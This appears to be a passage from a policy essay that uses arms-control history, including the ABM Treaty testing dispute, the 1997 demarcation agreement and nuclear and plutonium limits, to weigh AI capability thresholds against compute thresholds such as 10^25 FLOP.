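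The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an even closer precedent for a capability threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range "strategic" missiles but remained free to build defences against aircraft. To keep air defences from becoming missile defences, they promised not to give air-defence systems the ability to counter strategic missiles and not to test them "in an ABM mode". A system's abilities are hard to see from abroad, but each side could use satellites and radars to observe many of the other's tests and so check compliance with the testing ban.

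The phrase "in an ABM mode" soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974, American observers concluded that the Soviet Union had used a radar from its SA-5 air-defence system to track strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet government denied testing the radar in an ABM mode and noted that the treaty allowed radars to monitor a test range for safety. The activity stopped soon after the United States raised it in the treaty's joint commission, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a more detailed definition of the phrase.

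The difficulty returned in the 1990s, when both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles. No clear physical line separates these from strategic missiles, because the speed a missile needs rises smoothly with its range. Ignoring air resistance, it needs about 3 km a second to travel 1,000 km, 5 for 3,500 km and 7 for 10,000 km. In 1993 the United States proposed judging a defence only by the targets used in its tests. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors, since a fast one might stop a strategic missile even if it had never been tested against one.

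In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a compromise on the ABM Treaty. Interceptors with speeds up to 3 km a second would comply if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 km a second or with a range above 3,500 km. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but the parties could not agree whether these complied, so each country would decide for itself. Many Republicans in Congress opposed the deal as a restriction on American defences, and President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. It had not entered into force when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

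The missile-defence negotiators began with an ability and ended with speeds and distances, because these were easier to check. Drafters of an AI capability threshold may feel the same pressure. But a ban on testing could restrain missile defences because a general would be unlikely to rely on an interceptor that had never hit a realistic target. Banning AI tests would be perverse, since a company can discover a model's dangerous abilities through ordinary use, or never look for them while someone else does. An AI agreement would therefore have to require tests, and the side that ran them would have a reason to run them badly.

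### How conventional each line is

Capability and compute thresholds both use a number that could have been different, but capability thresholds are less conventional because they need not change when training methods improve. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of a hundred. A compute threshold would have to fall by the same factor to serve its purpose, while a threshold of 20% success by novices could stay where it was. The new method undermines the choice to measure compute, but the drafters of the capability threshold would have to revisit only how well their test still measures the ability.

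A capability threshold for a specific danger is conventional in where it sets the line but not in what it measures. The alcohol limit for drivers is similar. So is the significant quantity for plutonium, though to a lesser degree, because physics leaves a narrower range to choose from. A limit of 150 points on a general capability index is also partly conventional in what it measures, since a different mix of tests would rank some models differently.

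A threshold can be less conventional without being easier to keep. A Schelling-style defence of the compute threshold is that 10^25 FLOP is a short, memorable rule that leaves little to argue about, and that legislators have already used it. Two governments could argue for years over whether a model gave a novice "meaningful" help, but they would have fewer excuses with a count of operations. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did not mark a natural break either, yet both superpowers said in 1976 that they would observe it, about 14 years before the treaty came into force.

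This defence is persuasive, but a compute figure stands out less than it seems to. 10^24 and 10^26 are just as round as 10^25, and American states have already chosen 10^26. In practice, a line also stands out only if each side can see whether the other has crossed it. Seismologists could detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent even when they disagreed about its size. A training run gives off no comparable signal, and governments still rely mostly on developers' own figures.

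Some limits on AI systems are conspicuous in Schelling's sense because they are all-or-nothing. A rule such as "No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" needs no percentage, but it restricts what people let a system do, not what it is able to do. "No AI system may help anyone make a biological weapon" sounds equally clear, but nobody could apply it without percentages and comparison groups.

A visible convention also has to keep marking the same level of danger. The IAEA still used 8 kg for plutonium in 2022, 28 years after Cochran and Paine asked for a lower figure. It could do so partly because the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not fall every year. The compute needed for a dangerous ability does fall, so states that kept to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would permit more capable models every year.
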